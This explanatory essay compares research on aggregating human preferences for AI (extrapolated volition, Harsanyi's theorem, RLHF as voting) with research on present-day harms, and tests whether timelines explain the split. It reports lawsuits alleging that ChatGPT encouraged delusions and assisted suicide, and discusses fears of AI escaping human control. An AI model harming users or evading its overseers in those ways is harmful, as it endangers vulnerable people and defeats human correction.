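# Research on aggregating human preferences and research on present-day harms from AI: how the two relate

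## The two bodies of research and where they came from

Preference-aggregation research asks how an artificial intelligence (AI) system that serves many people should combine their differing preferences into one standard for its behaviour. Present-harms research studies the discrimination, injury and loss of privacy caused by AI systems already in use. The two developed among different people, who published in different places. Writers on AI often attribute this separation to a disagreement about how soon to expect transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. On this account, people who expect it soon study preference aggregation, while people who think it distant or unlikely study present-day harms.

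### Preference aggregation: from extrapolated volition to language models

The aggregation question entered AI through speculation about superintelligence, meaning a machine far more capable than any person. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, asked what goal programmers should give such a machine. He did not want the programmers to choose, because he saw them as "ordinary shmucks" who deserved no larger vote than anyone else. He proposed that the machine should work out what humanity would want under better conditions, and act on that. In his simplest example, a man called Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is box A, but his "volition" is box B, because he would have picked it had he known where the diamond was. Coherent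 extrapolated volition applies the same idea to all of humanity. It is "our wish if we knew more, thought faster", had become more like the people we would like to be, and had grown up further in one another's company.

The essay suggests how the machine should aggregate billions of such wishes but gives no formula. Yudkowsky rules out a simple majority vote. A faint and confused preference among 60% of humanity might lose to a strong and clear one among 10%. A wish would also count for less if the extrapolation gave no predictable answer, if the person contradicted himself, or if his present self could not follow the explanation. The machine would need less agreement to prevent something than to bring something about. In a note included in the published text, Yudkowsky calls the essay "already obsolete" and makes these rules optional.

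He also thought it was too early to argue over the machine's goal, because nobody yet knew how to make any goal stay fixed in a machine that rewrites its own code. So in the founding text of preference aggregation, urgency is a reason to work on something else first. This fits poorly with the idea that short deadlines push people towards aggregation.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom took up the approach in *Superintelligence* (2014), a book that did much to spread concern about superintelligent machines, and called it indirect normativity. *Indirect normativity*, an entry by Pablo on the Effective Altruism Forum, defines the term as specifying an AI's values by reference to something else, such as what a rational agent would value under idealised conditions, instead of writing the values down.

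Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, relied on observed behaviour instead of idealised preferences. His *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* restates the three principles of his book *Human Compatible* (2019): the machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences, it starts out uncertain what they are, and human behaviour is its ultimate source of information about them. Slides from one of his talks, which the Future of Life Institute (2019) published, give an example in which a person values a staple at 51 cents and a paperclip at 49, but a robot does not know this. The person first takes two staples, two paperclips or one of each, and the robot then makes 90 staples, 90 paperclips or 50 of each. Taking two staples is the best first move on its own, at $1.02, but the robot will infer that the person prefers staples and make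 90 of them, for a total of $46.92. If the person takes one of each, worth $1.00, the robot infers that the person hardly cares which it makes and produces 50 of each, for a total of $51.00.

With one person the robot has only to learn. With several it also has to weigh, and a slide headed "One robot, many humans" turns to that problem. The usual starting point is a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, set out its premises. Each person's preferences obey the axioms of expected utility theory, so that a function *Uᵢ*(*x*) can represent how much person *i* values outcome *x*. The AI system's preferences obey the same axioms. Everybody holds the same beliefs about what is likely. And whenever all the people prefer one outcome to another, so does the system. It then follows that the system's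 own utility function must be a weighted sum:

*U*(*x*) = *w*₁*U*₁(*x*) + *w*₂*U*₂(*x*) + … + *wₙUₙ*(*x*)

The theorem does not specify the weights. Harsanyi argued separately that they should be equal, since someone who did not know which of these people he would be should treat each possibility as equally likely. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt the premises, because a person may have no settled preference between two very different goods, and because comparing one person's gain with another's loss needs a moral justification that utility theory does not supply.

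Russell thinks adding up people's preferences handles diversity better than critics suppose. In an exchange Gardels reports in *Human-Compatible AI*, Russell argued that a machine maximising the total would follow Chinese preferences in matters affecting only Chinese people and American preferences in matters affecting only Americans. When a choice affects both, any decision-maker, whether a machine or the United Nations, has to make trade-offs. He still lists "social aggregation" among the open problems of his approach.

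Aggregation entered products less deliberately, through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce outputs that human raters prefer. As Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out, researchers first designed the method for a single person's preferences. Companies then applied it to the pooled choices of many raters.

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard procedure. A rater sees a prompt with two responses and marks the better one. Engineers use many such choices to train a reward model, which gives every response a single score *r*. They usually assume that a randomly drawn rater prefers response *y* to response *z* with probability 1/(1 + *e*^−(*r*(*y*) − *r*(*z*))), so equal scores mean an even split, and training adjusts the scores to best fit the recorded choices. The language model then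 produces responses, the reward model scores them, and further training makes high-scoring responses more likely, with a penalty for drifting far from the original model. In the ideal case, the new probability of a response is proportional to its old probability multiplied by *e*^(*βr*), where *β* sets how strongly training favors high scores. Suppose 60% of raters prefer *y* to *z*. The score of *y* is then about 0.4 higher. With *β* at 1, this lead multiplies the odds of *y* against *z* by 1.5. With *β* at 10, it multiplies them by about 58, so a modest majority among raters can become near-certainty in the model's responses.

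If raters disagree because they hold different values, the single score hides the disagreement. Halpern and colleagues note that the usual method treats such conflict as noise around a shared truth, but in effect applies a voting rule. This can hurt people studied in research on present-day harms. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that if most raters fail to notice anti-Semitic tropes or sexually demeaning images, a system that learns from their choices will almost certainly cause harm.

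Since about 2023 most aggregation research has concerned language models of this kind. The survey by Halpern and colleagues is about the ratings used to steer them, and the problem it describes arises without superintelligence. Public consultation has also turned to existing systems. In *Views on AI aren't binary*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) list the Alignment Assemblies of the Collective Intelligence Project, the projects OpenAI funded under the title Democratic Inputs to AI, and a Community Forum on generative AI that Meta announced. Yudkowsky had to imagine a machine acting for all humanity, but a chatbot with users in many countries now raises a version of the same question. The link between aggregation and short timelines (estimates that transformative AI will arrive soon) is therefore partly historical.

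### Discrimination, injury and loss of privacy

Present-harms research studies AI systems that people already use or that others already use on them. One such harm is discrimination, which occurs when a system treats members of some group worse than others or works less well for them. The best-known demonstration is *Gender Shades* (2018), in which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. The programs misclassified lighter-skinned men at most 0.8% of the time and darker-skinned women up to 34.7% of the time, a gap that an average over all faces would have mostly hidden.

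Later findings concerned medicine and language rather than faces. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) cite findings that a health algorithm in use referred too few Black patients for care, and that language models had a covert prejudice against speakers of a Black American dialect. They also cite a paper from the 2025 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics on harm to users who speak this dialect from alignment training itself, which includes RLHF.

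A present-day safety harm is a physical or psychological injury that a current system causes. Tech Policy Press (October 2026) reported in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that eight US state attorneys general sued OpenAI on October 14, after Florida had sued in June. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. According to the complaints, the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections". Anyone with the photographs and the programs could check the evidence in *Gender Shades*, whereas in these cases a court has to decide what part a conversation played in one person's injury.

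Privacy harm is the loss of control over information about oneself, whether a company trains a model on it, exposes it or passes it on. When Character.AI, a service offering artificial companions, went bankrupt in October 2026, the assets it could sell included its users' conversations. Forty-two state attorneys general objected, TechSpot reported in *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (November 2026). In December the company announced that a buyer had won its platform at auction, subject to court approval, and that user data would be transferred too, except the data of users under 18. Character.AI had also faced lawsuits over the deaths of users who were minors, so one product can raise questions of both injury and privacy.

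### From the first fairness workshops to FAccT

Research on discrimination gained its own venues within machine learning. In 2014 Solon Barocas and Moritz Hardt organised a workshop called Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning at NeurIPS (then NIPS), one of the field's main conferences. The workshop ran again in later years and led to a separate conference in 2018, where Buolamwini and Gebru presented *Gender Shades*. The Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society for computer scientists, later adopted the conference, now called FAccT.

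Its three key terms refer to different tasks. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) describe fairness research as work on bias in data and models, accountability research as the search for a person or institution that must answer for a harm, and transparency research as the effort to make automated decisions understandable to the people they affect. The wider community, usually called AI ethics, drew on critical theory and on science and technology studies as well as computer science, and this background shows in how its researchers explain harm. When a system does damage, Roytburg and Miller write, researchers in AI safety (the community that grew out of the worries of Yudkowsky and Bostrom) tend to look for a badly specified objective, while researchers in AI ethics look at the institutions around the system and the old inequalities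 it reproduces on a larger scale. The remedies AI ethics researchers propose therefore include regulation and giving the people affected a say in design.

Silva and Oduro measured how the two communities have grown, using 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. FAccT grew from 70 papers to 206. Ethics papers across all ten conferences rose from 318 to 1,213, which only kept pace with the growth of the conferences. About two thirds of these ethics papers appeared at general machine learning and language conferences. Safety papers rose from 34 to 1,282, or from 0.5% of the total to 6.4%, and overtook ethics papers in 2025. A language model sorted the papers by title and abstract, so borderline cases could account for safety's narrow lead in 2025, but not for its steep rise.

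In that count, 42% of the ethics papers are about discrimination and fairness, and another 23% are about privacy and surveillance. Silva and Oduro divided the two fields into 39 topics, but neither physical and psychological injury nor preference aggregation has its own topic. Parts of preference aggregation would fall under "alignment training" on the safety side and "participatory and community-centered design" on the ethics side. The familiar division between safety and ethics therefore corresponds poorly to the two bodies of research compared here.

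### What people mean by "safety" and "alignment"

Some writers use "AI safety" to mean preventing any harm from AI, and others to mean preventing only catastrophe. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) traces the catastrophic sense to the first uses of the phrase, and argues against a sharp disciplinary line between catastrophic and lesser risks. Silva and Oduro chose a narrow sense for their count because it governs what AI companies have promised to act on. The companies' published safety frameworks mostly concern weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI systems. Silva and Oduro found two exceptions. NVIDIA's framework covers "unlawful discrimination at scale", and Cohere's covers discriminatory outcomes in ordinary use.

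How "safety" is defined affects who counts as endangered. Bristow and colleagues object that reserving the word for human extinction implies that a biased system used by the police is not a safety matter for the people it misidentifies. The narrow sense also produces an odd result for the cases against OpenAI, because an injury to a child who talked to a chatbot is a safety harm in plain English, yet research on it may fall outside "AI safety".

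"Alignment" is even harder to define. Bristow and colleagues define it as the degree to which an AI system does what we want, but add that people disagree about what "what we want" means. Roytburg and Miller suggest that the safety community treats alignment as a problem of control, of how to keep a system to the objective its makers intended, while the ethics community treats it as a problem of justice and asks first whose interests the objective represents. In *Aligned with Whom?*, Korinek and Balwit (2022) use the word for both. They call a system directly aligned if it pursues its operator's goals, and socially aligned if it pursues goals that take account of everyone it affects. By their definition, a résumé-screening program that picks up a racial bias its developer was trying to avoid has an alignment failure, which a fairness researcher would call discrimination. Bristow and colleagues,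 however, think it euphemistic to call a biased decision about someone's job or criminal record a mere "misalignment".

Because "alignment" is used in so many ways, the people who work on it are also hard to place. According to *Measuring the Machine* (2026), they sometimes appear as a third camp beside ethics and safety, and sometimes as part of one or the other.

### The usual account of the split

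The dispute over whether to focus on present or future AI is older than the current generation of chatbots. Seth Baum's *Reconciliation between factions focused on near-term and long-term artificial intelligence* (2018) described "presentist" and "futurist" factions among AI experts. The dispute became public in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute published a letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful systems. Bristow and colleagues recount how other researchers concerned about AI attacked the letter for dwelling on speculative dangers while companies were already doing damage. Max Tegmark, a founder of the institute, put the opposing case bluntly in an interview that year, quoted by Silva and Oduro, saying that "once we're all extinct, you know, all these other issues cease to even matter."

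On this argument, if transformative AI is near, a small number of systems may soon make decisions on behalf of everyone, and researchers should settle how to combine everyone's preferences before that happens. If it is distant, that work can wait, and researchers should focus on the people whom existing systems harm. Those who study present-day harms also object that attention to remote catastrophes takes money and talent from marginalised people and postpones justice for them indefinitely, which Roytburg and Miller call the distraction argument. Those who work on aggregating preferences object that calls for justice or inclusion often give an engineer nothing definite to build.

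The usual account holds only if researchers choose their subject largely by their timelines and the subjects are separate enough that work on one is not also work on the other. Even the published literature gives reason to doubt that separation. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) compared the vocabularies of the two communities and found that worry about AI's poor grasp of pluralistic values, the problem that aggregation exists to solve, belongs mostly to AI ethics, which the usual account assigns to present harms. The following sections test both assumptions, beginning with timing.

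## Whether beliefs about timing explain the choice of subject

A researcher who has a view about when transformative AI will arrive still needs several other premises to decide what to study. People who agree about the date often disagree about those premises.

### From a date to a research subject

A researcher who expects transformative AI within five years and decides to work on preference aggregation is also assuming that the system will serve many people. But a system controlled by one company or government could also transform society, and the pressing question would then be who controls it.

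Geoffrey Miller, a psychologist, argued in *AI alignment with humans… but with which humans?* (2022) that alignment researchers usually picture either a single user or all of humanity and overlook the groups in between. He described a domestic robot that serves two parents, a teenager, a toddler and a grandparent with Alzheimer's, and a battlefield adviser to a US platoon whose lieutenant, sergeants and soldiers want different things. One reader replied that it is "totally fine" for an ordinary system to follow whoever bought it, and worried instead about AI that a laboratory builds without needing a buyer because it expects the AI to have a huge effect on the future. Miller and the reader could agree about when advanced AI will arrive and still disagree about which systems need to combine people's preferences.

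The researcher is also assuming that the system's values would be hard to change later. If its makers could correct it, they could start with a rough rule for weighing people's preferences and improve it as complaints came in. Companies retrain today's chatbots often, so they could fix a bad rule in the next version. The assumption is more plausible for a system that resists correction, or one that hospitals and courts depend on. Bristow and colleagues find that both communities fear that flaws built into the technology now will be harder to reverse in future. Someone who studies biased hiring software can therefore make this assumption as readily as someone who studies superintelligence.

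Research on aggregation also has to be finished in time, and a short timeline makes that less likely. As an invented example, suppose the researcher sees a 20% chance that transformative AI will arrive by 2030, and a 60% chance that the research will be ready if it does. The chance that the research is both needed by 2030 and ready is 0.2 × 0.6, or 12%. New evidence then raises the chance of arrival by 2030 to 80%, but suggests that it will come so early that the research has only a 15% chance of being ready. The combined chance is 0.8 × 0.15, which is still 12%. A much shorter timeline can therefore leave the case for a subject unchanged.

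People who expect transformative AI to be far off also need extra premises to conclude that they should study present-day harms. Research on aggregation can wait only if aggregation matters solely for transformative systems, but companies already pool the choices of many raters when they train chatbots. Choosing present-day harms also assumes that these harms would persist without the research. Bristow and colleagues expect bias and inequality to persist for the foreseeable future, so they call "near-term" an inaccurate label for them. Another of Miller's readers thought that a superintelligent AI aligned with humanity as a whole could settle the smaller conflicts. On that view, present-day harms will end when such a system arrives, but that will be too late for people harmed before then.

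People on each side have misread which premises the other relies on. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni answered Bostrom's warnings about superintelligence with survey data suggesting that experts did not expect it soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument does not require superintelligence to be imminent. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, recount the exchange and conclude that the real disagreement between Etzioni and Bostrom was about how important and feasible it is to work on the risk today.

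### Four combinations of timeline and subject

Beliefs about timing do not settle the choice of subject. Some researchers who expect transformative AI soon study aggregation and others study present-day harms, and the same is true of researchers who think it is distant.

In May 2023, OpenAI's leaders called for aggregating public preferences while suggesting that highly capable AI might be near. Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote in *Governance of superintelligence* that AI might exceed expert skill in most fields within ten years, and that people around the world should decide democratically on the limits and default behaviour of such systems. Three days later, OpenAI offered ten grants of $100,000 for experiments in how to run such a democratic process.

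Anthropic studies present-day harms from AI while also holding that much larger effects could come soon. In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), the company wrote that AI's effects might rival those of the industrial revolution and could start to arrive within a decade. Later that year, its researchers Alex Tamkin, Amanda Askell and colleagues published *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*. They used a language model to generate prompts for 70 kinds of decision that someone might hand over to AI, such as whether to approve a loan, and varied the age, race and gender of the person concerned. In some settings these details changed Claude 2's decisions, and added instructions reduced the effect. The timeline is the company's, and its individual researchers may hold others. More generally, Justen reports in *A guide to the AI tribes* that the safety community's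 concerns have expanded since 2023 to include child safety and job losses.

Russell is among those who worked on aggregation even though they thought the date was distant. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he gave his own timeline as about eighty years, which he called more conservative than that of a typical AI researcher. The book also sets out his preference-based approach, including the problem of how one machine should serve many people. He thought the work should start early because nobody could say how long it would take.

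Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor fit the usual account best. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AI to electricity and the internet and expect its transformative effects to take decades. Their book *AI Snake Oil* (2024) criticises software now in use that is supposed to predict crime or job performance.

Some people with short timelines do not want AI to aggregate preferences at all. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) treats it as plausible that very capable AI will arrive before 2030, and defines misalignment as an AI knowingly causing harm against its developer's intent. This is close to what Korinek and Balwit call direct alignment. Yudkowsky, who founded preference aggregation in AI, gave it up as a first goal partly because he thought time was short. By the time he wrote *AGI Ruin*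 (2022), he was convinced that lethal AI was close. In it he judged coherent extrapolated volition far too complex for a first attempt and wrote of building a system that lets its makers correct it.

Social choice theorists do not need to predict when AI will transform society. Harsanyi's theorem holds whenever its premises do, and he proved it in 1955. According to Bender's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), John McCarthy coined the term "artificial intelligence" in a grant proposal that same year. Bender, a linguist and prominent critic of the AI industry, is also hard to classify by her beliefs about timing, because she denies that the term names a coherent set of technologies. If she is right, it is unclear what the question of when AI will transform society is about.

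### What "near-term" and "long-term" run together

Prunkl and Whittlestone found that writers use the labels "near-term" and "long-term" inconsistently. One guide to the field defined near-term issues as those society is dealing with today, but defined long-term issues by how advanced the AI is. Prunkl and Whittlestone separate four dimensions, each a matter of degree: whether a project studies current systems or much more advanced ones (capabilities), whether it studies immediate effects on society or much later ones (impacts), how well people understand the problem (certainty), and whether the project considers harms of every size or gives priority to the largest (extremity).

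The table applies these definitions to the audit of face-analysis programs in *Gender Shades*, Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition, and current work on voting rules for language models. The first two are from opposite ends of the field.

| Dimension | *Gender Shades* | Coherent extrapolated volition | Voting rules for language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Programs on sale at the time | A superintelligent machine | Current chatbots |
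| Impacts | Immediate | The whole human future | Mostly immediate |
| Certainty | Measured error rates | Highly speculative | Proofs about the rules, less known about effects on users |
| Extremity | Serious for the people misclassified | Survival of humanity | Often slight for each user, but very many users |

The first two projects differ on every row, which is why the labels seem to fit them. The project in the last column is close to *Gender Shades* on capabilities and impacts, although people usually group all aggregation research with work on superintelligence.

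Research on current systems can also be about distant effects. Prunkl and Whittlestone ask whether today's algorithms could entrench inequality beyond repair, or permanently change what people expect of privacy. They think researchers neglected such questions because neither label covered them. They placed the AI Now Institute, a research group in New York, among those studying the immediate effects of current systems, and Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI among those studying the long-term effects of systems at every level of capability.

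Prunkl and Whittlestone treat the certainty and extremity of a problem as motives for working on it. The funder Open Philanthropy explained its interest in advanced AI by saying that, other things equal, it preferred to work on developments that would affect more people more deeply. Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher, compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, because he thought nobody could work productively on a problem so little understood. Prunkl and Whittlestone suspect that the tension between working on extreme problems and working on well-understood ones contributes much to the division in the field. Timing matters here only indirectly, because distant problems are usually harder to understand.

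More recent definitions leave out dates. To count papers, Silva and Oduro defined ethics research as concerned with harms to people and groups, including the unjust distribution of burdens, and safety research as concerned with highly capable systems.

### Moral priorities, methods and loss of control

Bristow and colleagues describe a moral difference that would remain even if everyone agreed on when advanced AI will arrive. The safety community has a mainly utilitarian agenda of protecting the greatest number of people, including future generations. The ethics community leans towards egalitarian or prioritarian views. Prioritarians hold that a benefit matters more when it goes to someone worse off. Prunkl and Whittlestone point out that someone with this conviction is likely to study what AI means for social justice, however uncertain or extreme the alternatives may be. The same conviction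 also explains why the complaint that long-term risk distracts from present harm has moral force for people who have no opinion about timing.

The same moral disagreement comes up within aggregation research. Harsanyi gives everyone's interests equal weight, as a utilitarian would, while a prioritarian would give more weight to gains for people who are badly off. So a prioritarian has a reason to work on aggregation, and a utilitarian has a reason to work on discrimination if it harms enough people.

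Training may also affect which subjects researchers choose. The safety community has roots in control theory, the mathematics of keeping a system on course, while much of AI ethics draws on critical theory. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, found that only the ethics papers in their collection discussed methods in which affected people take part, and that most work on the inner mechanisms of neural networks appeared only among the safety papers. A researcher with ten years of practice in one method will probably not switch because a forecast changed. But perhaps the most striking overlap they found was in methods for learning people's values and preferences, which both communities study. Differences in method therefore explain the divide between the two communities better than they explain who works on aggregation.

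According to Bristow and colleagues, disagreement about whether AI will escape human control is arguably one of the root differences between the AI safety and AI ethics communities. They say the safety community thinks people will eventually be able to build agents that nobody can control, while the ethics community thinks the chance of this is negligible for the foreseeable future. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a similar division among AI experts, between those who see AI as a controllable tool and those who see it as an uncontrollable agent. The experts who saw AI as a tool also wanted artificial general intelligence (AGI) built sooner. However, the survey asked when they wanted AGI, not when they expected it, and the association cannot show which belief came first.

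Fear of losing control of AI distinguishes safety researchers from ethics researchers quite well, but it poorly predicts who studies aggregation. People who think AI is likely to escape human control have reason to work on control first, as Yudkowsky did, while those who expect very powerful AI to remain obedient have more reason to ask whose preferences it will follow. Money also plays some part. *Measuring the Machine* counts financial interests and competition among the contributing causes, but warns that blaming them alone would be simplistic.

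### The complaint that ethics research gives engineers nothing to build

Roytburg and Miller use the term "scoping argument" for the complaint that calls for justice or inclusion give engineers nothing definite to build, and that criticism of whole institutions is hard to turn into code. If the complaint is right, a researcher might choose aggregation simply because it comes with mathematics, whatever they believe about timing.

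Roytburg and Miller cite Luke Munn's *The Uselessness of AI Ethics* (2023) for the complaint, but Munn's criticism was narrower. He objected to the many ethical principles published by companies and governments, which he found too vague to apply and without consequences for those who ignore them. He wanted more attention to broader systems of oppression and to narrower questions of accuracy and auditing, and both kinds of work are common in research on present-day harms.

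That research has also produced tools that engineers can use directly. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh list tests for bias, datasheets that record where training data came from, and model cards, short documents that state what a model is for and how well it performs. Justen notes that model cards are now in wide use. *Gender Shades* gave companies a number to reduce. Some of the remaining recommendations, such as a right to appeal against an automated decision, are addressed to legislators, so it is not a flaw that engineers cannot put them into a training run.

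Aggregation research is open to the same complaint. Yudkowsky gave no formula for extrapolating anyone's wishes, and Harsanyi's theorem does not specify the weights. The mathematics is exact, but someone still has to decide whose preferences count and how much. Roytburg and Miller take no position on the scoping argument, and suggest that a just system also has to be robust and controllable. The complaint is fair for some papers in both bodies of research.

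### Two positions from November 2026

Forecasts have changed fast enough in 2026 to test how closely anyone's research could follow them. The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI goes from automating all programming to superintelligence during that year. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace the scenario predicted. But the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* reported that Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for AI that a company would rather keep than its human programmers had moved earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028. The August update shortened timelines only slightly.

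On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They use the term for the point at which a company would choose AI researchers alone over the best human researchers without AI. This was a large change from August, when Kokotajlo, the member who expected it soonest, had given even odds of its arrival before 2029. The group also estimated a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

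Their main evidence came from METR, which evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. The forecasters took this to mean that AI was multiplying the pace of progress by about 1.7. In August, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November below 4%. Their simple extrapolations of recent trends now place the arrival of the automated researcher between mid-2027 and mid-2028. They published in haste and say the modelling may contain errors, but they think these are very unlikely to overturn the main conclusions.

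On the same day, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a new research organisation and set out a different view in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They call advanced AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly. But they think how fast people and organisations change will limit its effects on society more than its abilities will. For instance, AI may well speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. They would then ask how testing could be faster. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones, and report that expert reviewers rejected research papers written by leading AI agents.

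The two groups are partly answering different questions. Lifland and colleagues forecast what AI will be able to do, while Kapoor and colleagues focus on how fast society will change as a result. Prunkl and Whittlestone drew this distinction between capabilities and impacts. A person could accept the 2027 date for the automated researcher and still expect courts and hospitals to take much longer to change. The groups also disagree about how AI would come to automate its own research. But both now call AI transformative, so the description of one side as people who think transformation unlikely no longer fits some of its best-known members.

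Neither group reaches the conclusion the usual account predicts. Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, because they think that companies are not on track to align such a system and that China could probably steal the method for training it. Kapoor and colleagues want to measure particular benefits and harms, study disruption to jobs, and make society more resilient. Measuring harms overlaps with present-harms research, but they mainly want to adapt institutions to advanced AI.

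### What short timelines would and would not change

If the November forecast is right, slow projects lose much of their value. An attempt to work out what humanity would want under ideal conditions might not finish in two years, and a decade-long study of how automated hiring affects careers might not either. Because the dates are uncertain, Google DeepMind's researchers call for an "anytime" approach, which developers could put in place if very capable AI came soon. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues make a similar case in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). They plan to start with a guardrail, a program that estimates how badly an AI's response to a request could turn out, while also working on a more ambitious design with stronger guarantees.

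The same advice favours work on current models in both bodies of research. A team could change how it combines raters' choices in its next training run, then test the resulting model for discrimination before release. Short timelines would therefore affect the kind of project researchers choose within each subject more than their choice of subject.

Some work is useful under any forecast. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends that governments build technical expertise and the capacity to evaluate AI systems whether transformative AI arrives in 2030 or 2050. By contrast, the case for strict near-term safety requirements depends on short timelines, and the case for waiting to see how jobs change depends on longer ones. An evaluation team that can detect a dangerous ability could also measure unequal error rates if asked.

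A short timeline does not make the harm a system does to someone this year any less serious, and it gives a prioritarian no reason to stop putting the worst off first. It could even strengthen the case for studying present-day harms, because if the values of powerful systems will soon become hard to change, so will any prejudice those systems have learned from their raters.

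## What studies of researchers and the public show

If preference aggregation and present-day harms were separate subjects, different people would work on them and worry about different things. Publication records and surveys give some evidence on both points, but nearly all of these studies divide researchers into AI safety and AI ethics rather than by these two subjects.

### Who writes papers with whom

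Roytburg and Miller measured how often the safety and ethics communities collaborate. They collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, and searched them for 114 safety terms, such as "reward hacking", and 102 ethics terms, such as "algorithmic bias". They then used a language model to discard papers whose main subject was neither safety nor ethics, which left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

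Roytburg and Miller also used the search terms to label each paper. They divided the number of safety terms a paper matched by the total number of terms it matched from both lists. A score of 1 made it a safety paper, a score of 0 made it an ethics paper, and anything in between made it "mixed". Safety and ethics papers each made up about 45% of the total, and mixed papers the remaining tenth. They also scored each author based on all of his or her papers. To study collaboration, they kept only the 4,564 authors with at least two papers.

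Among these authors, 83.1% of co-author ties joined two people from the same community. For safety authors, 73.5% of ties were to other safety authors, and for ethics authors, 68.2% were to other ethics authors. Both percentages are lower than the overall figure because a tie between the communities counts in each community's total but only once in the overall total. For every 100 ties between the communities, there were about 277 within safety and 214 within ethics.

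These percentages probably overstate the separation. They are consistent with each other only if every author is counted on one side or the other, but 51% of the 4,564 authors are mixed, so Roytburg and Miller must have assigned mixed authors to a side. Every tie between the communities involves a mixed author, because a joint paper counts towards both coauthors' scores. If someone with only safety papers wrote a paper with someone with only ethics papers, at least one of them would become mixed.

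Writing papers together also makes researchers' labels more alike. An ethics researcher who joins a safety team for several papers may end up with a safety label, and her ties to the team then count as ties within safety. Roytburg and Miller found far less clustering in networks where they had shuffled the labels at random. But shuffled labels do not depend on who wrote with whom, so this comparison cannot show how much of the clustering comes from the labelling method.

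They also traced the shortest chains of co-authors connecting safety authors to ethics authors. The 1% of authors with the most co-authors, about 46 people, were on 58.0% of these chains. Roytburg and Miller conclude that exchange between the communities depends on a few individuals, and they recommend shared venues and benchmarks to broaden it. But in the networks with shuffled labels, the same 1% were on 52.9% of the chains. A few very well-connected people would link almost any two groups in this network, and the boundary between safety and ethics adds only about five percentage points to their share of the chains.

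The same is true of their finding that the connections are fragile. When they removed the 50 best-connected authors, the share of chains that ran through the top 1% fell to 13.2% with the real labels and 14.1% with shuffled labels. When they removed 100 authors, both shares fell to zero.

Their measure of distance gives better evidence of separation. Within five co-authorship steps, 16.9% of pairs of one safety author and one ethics author are connected, compared with 21.5% when the labels are shuffled. But according to an appendix, only 15.0% of pairs of ethics authors are connected within five steps, compared with 23.6% of pairs of safety authors. A typical ethics author is therefore more likely to be connected within five steps to a given safety author than to another ethics author. At three steps the reverse is true, with 1.8% of cross-community pairs connected and 2.3% of ethics pairs.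 Ethics researchers seem to work in small clusters with few links between them, and this accounts for some of the distance between the communities.

Co-authorship also misses other kinds of contact, since a safety researcher may read and use a fairness paper without meeting its authors. Roytburg and Miller accept that they measured social separation, not a lack of influence. When they linked papers that share an author, instead of authors who share a paper, the proportion of ties within a community fell to 71.2%.

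### Where the count puts aggregation papers

Neither list of search terms includes social choice, voting or preference aggregation. A paper about voting rules for language models would enter the collection only if it also used a term from one of the lists, and that term would decide its label. "Human feedback" is on the safety list, so a paper that applies a voting rule to RLHF would probably count as safety. "Participatory AI" is on the ethics list, so a paper about a citizens' assembly that sets rules for a chatbot would probably count as ethics. A paper that used both terms would count as mixed. The instructions for the language model also put "value alignment" under safety.

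Research on present-day harms is also split between safety and ethics. Discrimination and privacy are on the ethics list, but the instructions include, as an example of a safety paper, a method for making language models less likely to produce harmful content, which users of current systems already face. The 83.1% figure doesn't measure how often people who study aggregation work with people who study present-day harms, because some of their collaborations would count as ties within safety and others as ties within ethics.

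The labels contain errors as well. In a test on 225 papers that people had sorted by hand, the search terms wrongly flagged 41.3% of the papers they should have excluded from safety and 56% of those they should have excluded from ethics. Roytburg and Miller added the language model for this reason, and its output matched one human annotator's decisions in 109 of 120 cases and another's in 113. But the model only filtered papers, and their labels still came from the search terms.

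### What peer-reviewed safety research is about

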